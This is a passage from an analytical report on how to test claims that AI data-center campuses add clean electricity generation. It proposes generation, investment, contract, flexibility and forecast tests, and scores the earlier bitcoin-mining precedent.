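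It is harder to measure how clean plants respond. In George and colleagues' five American mining states, the margin of error for non-fossil generation was about plus or minus 480 GWh a month. The campus uses about 660 GWh a month, and 40 percent of that is 260 GWh. If data from other states are equally noisy, researchers would need about 17 states, each with a campus this size, just to bring the margin down to 260 GWh. Large campuses cluster in a few states, so researchers may never be able to settle the question with statewide totals. They would probably do better to measure the response of fossil plants and find the clean response by subtraction, after allowing for power from neighboring grids.

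Companies also choose sites with cheap power, and many of those places are windy or sunny. Suppose clean generation in a windy region was already growing by 2 TWh a year before the campus opened. Five years after the opening, clean generation is up by 10 TWh, more than the campus uses. If a similar windy region without a campus gained 9 TWh, the campus accounts for at most 1 TWh of the increase, or about an eighth of its own consumption. Comparing the windy region with an average one would greatly overstate the campus's effect.

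### Which plants get built, canceled or kept open

Generation records can't show why a plant exists. EIA's monthly list of generators is more useful for finding out, because it covers planned, finished, canceled and retired plants. EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026) uses the list to track solar farms with batteries. Taylor and Reolfi used EIA's lists to count canceled projects.

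The best comparison pairs a utility area where a company has signed up for a large campus with an area that had similar wind, sun, fuel prices, state laws and growth beforehand. In this invented example, the two areas look like this five years after the signing:

| | With the campus (MW) | Without it (MW) | Difference (MW) | Extra generation (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar finished | 1,500 | 900 | 600 | 1.3 |
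| Gas finished | 700 | 300 | 400 | 2.1 |
| Coal kept open past its closing date | 300 | 0 | 300 | 1.1 |

The company could truthfully advertise that solar accounts for most of the extra new capacity. But the extra solar generates only 17 percent as much electricity as the campus uses, and existing plants have to produce another 3.4 TWh. If those plants burn gas, the campus adds about 3.3 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. That is slightly more than if gas had supplied it entirely, because the coal plant's extra emissions outweigh the savings from the solar farms.

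Only finished plants, or plants well into construction, should count. Announcements of new demand are unreliable too. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, said in November that speculation by developers had inflated the lists of users waiting to connect, especially in Texas. His statement carries some weight because Vistra benefits when investors expect high demand, so he had a reason not to say it. Researchers should therefore count demand from the day a company signs a contract with money at stake. That is becoming easier because utilities are adopting special rates for large users to weed out speculative projects, according to *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026).

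Two utility areas in the same market are a poor comparison, because a solar farm in one can serve a data center campus in the other. Comparing whole markets avoids this problem but leaves very few cases, and Texas dominates them. About half of the country's planned clean capacity is in Texas, California and Arizona, and about half of its planned fossil capacity is in Texas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania, according to Taylor and Reolfi. Researchers should publish the result with and without Texas.

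The early expiry of federal wind and solar tax credits also hits windy and sunny areas harder than others, so subtracting the national trend doesn't remove its effect. It helps to match areas by wind and sun, and to compare projects that started before the July 2026 deadline separately from those that started after it.

### When a campus falls through

AI has had many small shocks but none as large or sudden as China's mining ban. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that residents have fought data centers in hundreds of American towns over the past year, and that 71 percent of Americans would now oppose one near their home, up from 42 percent last year.

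If AI demand leads developers to build clean power, they should cancel some clean projects when a campus is canceled. Suppose a town blocks a 1 GW campus that 2 GW of planned solar farms were due to serve. Developers canceled 4.7 percent of planned clean capacity in 2025, and at that rate they would probably cancel about 180 MW of the 2 GW over two years anyway. If they cancel 1,400 MW, about 1,200 MW depended on the campus, enough to generate a third of the electricity the campus would have used. If nearly all of the 2 GW goes ahead, the farms did not depend on the campus, and similar contracts elsewhere deserve less credit for adding clean power.

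When a company cancels a data center campus because the region is short of power, the shortage also affects which plants get built, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the cancellation. A cancellation caused by a local vote is better evidence, particularly if the vote was close, because a town that narrowly blocks a campus probably resembles one that narrowly allows it.

Limits on new connections take much longer than a ban to have an effect. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin in the early 2020s, but data centers' share of Irish electricity kept rising as companies with existing contracts filled their buildings. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but it generates nearly all its power from gas, so the pause provides little evidence about clean plants.

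The blocked campus may also open somewhere else. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico opposes moratoria on data centers because "it will simply push them to the places with the lowest standards" (E&E News, *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*). Relocation offset about a third of the effect of China's mining ban. George and colleagues think data centers may be less mobile than mines, but note that cloud companies can send computing work to other sites. Researchers would therefore have to track each project, and each company's total consumption, across state lines, as well as the local drop in demand.

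In a filing about PJM, the US Department of Energy asked for a way to track whether each project "enters into service ... or is delayed, reduced, or cancelled", according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). The department wanted these records so that PJM could charge the right customers for new plants, but researchers could also use them as their list of shocks.

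### What a contract changed

A public ledger of clean power contracts would list each plant's name, location and opening date, the date the company signed, the date the plant's owner secured a loan, the price, and any other buyer who wanted the power. If the plant opened or its owner secured the loan before the company signed, the contract probably did not cause anyone to build the plant.

Signing before the loan isn't enough to prove additionality, because another buyer might have come along. Losing bids can help show how many farms would have been built anyway. When a company asks developers for offers, it usually receives many more than it needs. Suppose it signs with ten solar farms, and four years later nine of them are running. Six of the ten that narrowly missed out are running too. In that case, the contracts raised a farm's chance of completion from 60 to 90 percent, so about three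 in ten of the contracts added a farm, even though all ten would have passed the test of signing before the loan.

Even this can mislead if the losing farms went ahead because another AI company bought their power. One company's contracts then add little clean power, although AI demand as a whole may have added a good deal. The ledger therefore needs to record who bought the losing farms' power.

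Companies announce the size of most deals but seldom the price or the date of the loan, and they almost never publish losing bids. FERC already makes many sellers report wholesale contracts every quarter, but those reports omit most Texas plants, which FERC does not regulate, and generally omit virtual agreements. Companies can reasonably keep prices secret for a few years, but they have less obvious reason to withhold loan dates.

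### Metered cuts in the dirtiest hours

A campus that advertises flexible demand should use less power when clean power is scarce. EIA's hourly data are good enough to identify the 876 hours, a tenth of the year, when wind, solar and other clean plants supply the least. The test compares the campus's metered consumption in those hours with what it would otherwise have used.

A company can inflate that baseline by running extra work beforehand. The grid operator can prevent this by picking 40 of the 876 hours at random and asking for a cut in each at short notice. It can then measure normal consumption in the hours it didn't pick. One summer and one winter would be enough for a first result.

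The meter has to cover all the power used on the site, including power from diesel generators and gas turbines, or the company could pass the test by burning its own fuel. If the company moves work to another city, researchers should subtract the increase in electricity use there from the reduction at the original site.

An average cut of 25 percent over the 876 hours would be a good result, but it would save only about 200 GWh a year. At a gas plant's emission rate, that avoids roughly 80,000 tons of carbon dioxide, whereas supplying the whole campus with gas would emit about 3.2 million tons a year. A company could therefore pass this test and still add a great deal to emissions.

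### A forecast that can fail

Only a model can estimate total emissions in a world without the campus. Models rely on many assumptions, and an analyst who sees the results first can choose assumptions that favor a particular conclusion. To prevent this, the analyst should publish the model, fuel prices, demand forecast and list of expected power plants before the campus opens, along with model runs with and without the campus.

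Five years later, the analyst replaces the forecast fuel prices, weather, policies and demand with the actual values, changes nothing else in the model, and runs it again with the campus included. If the model reproduces the plants developers built and the fuel those plants burned, the run without the campus becomes a believable counterfactual. Otherwise, nobody should use the model to estimate the campus's effect.

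Many models will probably fail this check. In the model of Texas by Bruno and colleagues, the state had 34 GW of wind without mining, and the Texas share of mining added about 2 GW. Texas actually had roughly 40 GW at the end of 2024. An analyst who assumed the model was exact would credit miners with 6 GW of wind farms, when most of that difference has other causes. The gap isn't a fault in the work, because Bruno and colleagues were describing a fully adjusted grid, not forecasting 2024. But even with mining included, the model is about 4 GW below the actual total, which shows that a model's error can be twice the effect in question.

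Demand forecasts also change a lot. According to Taylor and Reolfi, EIA projected in 2023 that US electricity demand would grow 14 to 28 percent between 2025 and 2050, and it now projects 25 to 50 percent. The later forecast already includes much of the AI demand, so using it unchanged for the run without the campus makes the campus's effect look too small. For that run, the analyst should therefore subtract the campus's demand from whichever forecast they use.

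### What the public can see

Much of the evidence about power plants is public, while most of the evidence about data centers is not.

| Evidence | Public now | Missing or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil plants' output | Hourly, for each plant over 25 MW | Many small generators on data center sites |
| Planned, canceled and retired plants | Monthly, for each plant | Which data center, if any, a plant was meant to serve |
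| Data centers' electricity use | National and state estimates | Hourly readings, which utilities and grid operators hold |
| Clean power contracts | Companies' announcements | Most prices, loan dates and losing bids |
| Planned data centers | Announcements and some permits | Which projects have signed with a utility, and which are duplicates |

Several new rules would fill some of these gaps. On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed an annual survey of every US data center with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, about 1,400 in all. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA plans to run the survey in 2027, covering 2026, and to publish only aggregate figures. The agency is taking comments until 26 January and estimates that the survey would cost companies $1.16 million a year in total, or about $830 per filing.

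EIA has not yet said whether companies would have to answer, though its administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that he planned a mandatory survey after a round of pilots (EIA (2026)). If answering is optional, companies with the best figures will be the most likely to reply.

Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December (Blum, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, 2026). The act mostly speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and other projects, but it would also make utilities report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Each utility's figures would be very useful for comparing areas with and without data centers.

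FERC has approved a PJM plan that requires utilities to add users of 50 MW or more to a registry, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). The forced cuts that PJM proposed in July (*PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, Aton, 2026) would test flexibility well if PJM published the meter readings. In Texas, a June 2025 law requires new users of 75 MW or more to tell their utility if they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state, which should expose some duplicate requests.

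Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their yearly energy use and how much of it renewable contracts cover. The EU publishes only totals and averages, so outsiders can't check a particular site. A California law calls for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report emissions from purchased electricity starting in 2026, but for the whole company rather than for each site.

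None of these rules would give the public hourly consumption for a named campus or a full ledger of contracts. Senator Warren's office has asked EIA to collect data centers' hourly, annual and peak consumption and the prices they pay, partly to check the pledge that seven technology companies signed at the White House. Utilities already meter large users at least every hour for billing, so collecting the figures would be cheap. The companies' stronger objection is that a competitor could use hourly readings to work out how many chips a site has and when it trains a model. Publishing the readings a year late or giving approved researchers access to confidential records would reduce that risk. The federal law behind EIA's survey allows such access.

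### The 2024 survey of miners

The EIA tried to collect this kind of evidence with a survey of bitcoin miners, which it launched in late January 2024 and later abandoned. The survey was mandatory and covered 82 mining companies, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024). The environmental group Sierra Club (2024) argued that grid operators needed the data to plan for the new demand.

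EIA used emergency authority to skip the usual public comment period. On 22 February, Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council sued, calling the urgency "contrived and self-inflicted", according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024). They also objected that the government wanted proprietary information, an argument their lawyers at Gray Reed (2024) later repeated. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and on 1 March the two sides settled. EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy every answer it had received, according to Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle*.

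The miners had a fair point about procedure. American mining had been growing quickly since 2021, so EIA had time for an ordinary survey with public comment, the approach it is now taking with data centers. But the settlement left researchers with only the agency's rough estimate of mining's share of US electricity, a range that Utility Dive reported. The top of the range is nearly four times the bottom, so nobody can calculate how much clean power miners added for each megawatt-hour they used.

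EIA has moved much more slowly with data centers. On 25 March 2026 it started three voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and it identified 196 companies to survey (EIA (2026)). Abbey said the pilots would produce "a patchwork quilt" of information before a national survey, according to Kearney of Reuters. In the pilots, EIA is asking about power that data centers generate on site, which is missing from both utilities' sales figures and hourly grid data.

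The slower approach is less likely to end in court, but the first national figures will describe 2026, when OpenAI's Abilene campus and many others were already running. Any comparison of the years before and after those campuses opened will have to rely on utilities' records or on estimates.

### A scorecard for a 1 GW campus

The thresholds below are for the hypothetical campus on the grid that is 40 percent clean. The exact figures are debatable, but the company and its critics should agree on them before the campus opens.

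| Test | When to check | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Opening day, then year 4 for losing bids | At least 3.2 TWh a year from new clean plants that needed the contract | Less than 0.8 TWh |
| Flexibility | Year 1 | Consumption falls by at least 25% in the 876 hours with the least clean power | It falls by less than 5% |
| Investment | Years 3 and 5 | Extra clean plants, finished or under construction, can generate at least 3.2 TWh a year | Less than 0.8 TWh |
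| Generation | Year 2 as a warning, year 5 for a verdict | Fossil plants generate less than 4.7 TWh a year extra | More than 7.1 TWh |
| Shocks | Two years after a similar campus is canceled | Its cancellation stops clean plants that would have generated at least 3.2 TWh a year | Less than 0.8 TWh |
| Total emissions | Years 5 and 10 | No higher than without the campus | More than 1.9 million tons a year higher |

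The upper threshold of 3.2 TWh is where the grid's clean share starts to rise. The lower threshold of 0.8 TWh is a tenth of the campus's consumption, and ordinary differences between two areas could easily produce that much. Results between the two thresholds leave the question undecided. The emissions test is stricter, because a campus that just meets the 3.2 TWh target still adds about 1.9 million tons a year. If emissions rise by less than that, the campus's owner can claim to have made the grid's mix cleaner, but not to have cut emissions.

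Suppose the company claims to match all its electricity use with clean power. It buys 5.7 TWh a year from a nuclear plant that was already running profitably and 2.2 TWh from a new 1 GW solar farm, which had no loan and no other buyer when the company signed. On opening day, the contract test gives 2.2 TWh of additional generation and is inconclusive. In year four, the losing bids show that similar farms had a 60 percent chance of being built without a contract, while 90 percent of those with contracts were finished. The additional generation is therefore only about 0.7 TWh, and the test counts against the claim. In year five, the investment test gives the extra 1.3 TWh of solar from the earlier example and is still inconclusive. The emissions test shows an increase of 3.3 million tons and counts against the claim.

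The two tests can disagree because the contract test misses plants that developers build when demand raises prices, while the investment test includes them. The investment test also accounts for farms that another buyer gave up because the AI company outbid it. When the tests disagree, the investment test deserves more weight if its comparison areas are good. The contract test is still worth running because it gives a result years sooner.

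### Scoring the miners

Square's April 2021 forecast was specific enough to test, since it paired each gigawatt of mining with 5 GW of wind and solar. At that ratio, the 3 to 10 GW of American mining in 2023 would have helped to build 15 to 50 GW of clean plants.

| Test | What the record shows | When someone could have known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, at single plants | The Hardin coal plant ran on 236 days in nine months, compared with 46 in all of 2020 | Late 2021 | Early warning |
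| Total emissions | Bruno and colleagues found emissions 60% higher with mining, or 5% higher if miners always stopped on request | September 2022 | Against |
| Contracts | One new clean plant, of 3.8 MW | End of 2022 | Against |
| Flexibility | Demand 39% lower on summer afternoons, but little related to net load over the whole period | End of 2022 | Undecided |
| Shocks | Bitcoin lost three-quarters of its value within a year, and solar construction in Texas continued | 2023 | Weakly against |
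| Generation, across states | Fossil plants met more than four-fifths of demand | Late 2023 | Strong warning |
| Investment | No fair comparison of areas with and without mines | Not yet | No result |

The scorecard would have shown the problem by the end of 2022, about 20 months after Square published its forecast. The contract test gives the most convincing early result. It was fair to expect signed contracts by then, though not finished wind farms, and the miners with the most to gain from announcing contracts had almost none. Even if outsiders had missed 99 percent of the contracted capacity, the total would have been about 0.4 GW, compared with 15 GW at the bottom of the range.

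The forecast does better on clean capacity and the clean share, both of which miners raise in Bruno and colleagues' model. Most of that growth comes through prices, so a ledger of contracts would not capture it. A regulator who looked only at those two measures in 2022 would have had no reason to worry, although the same model also showed emissions rising.

A careless investment test that compared Texas with the rest of the country would have made miners appear responsible for much of the state's solar boom, although few of the new solar farms were linked to a miner. A fair test needs the list of mines and their sizes that EIA never completed.

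The statewide generation test took the longest to appear. George and colleagues published it in August 2026, five years after the ban, using data that end in July 2023. They had to wait for miners to move and for records to build up, but they spent the last three years on analysis and writing. A regulator who wants a warning in a campus's second year would have to commission the study before the campus opens.
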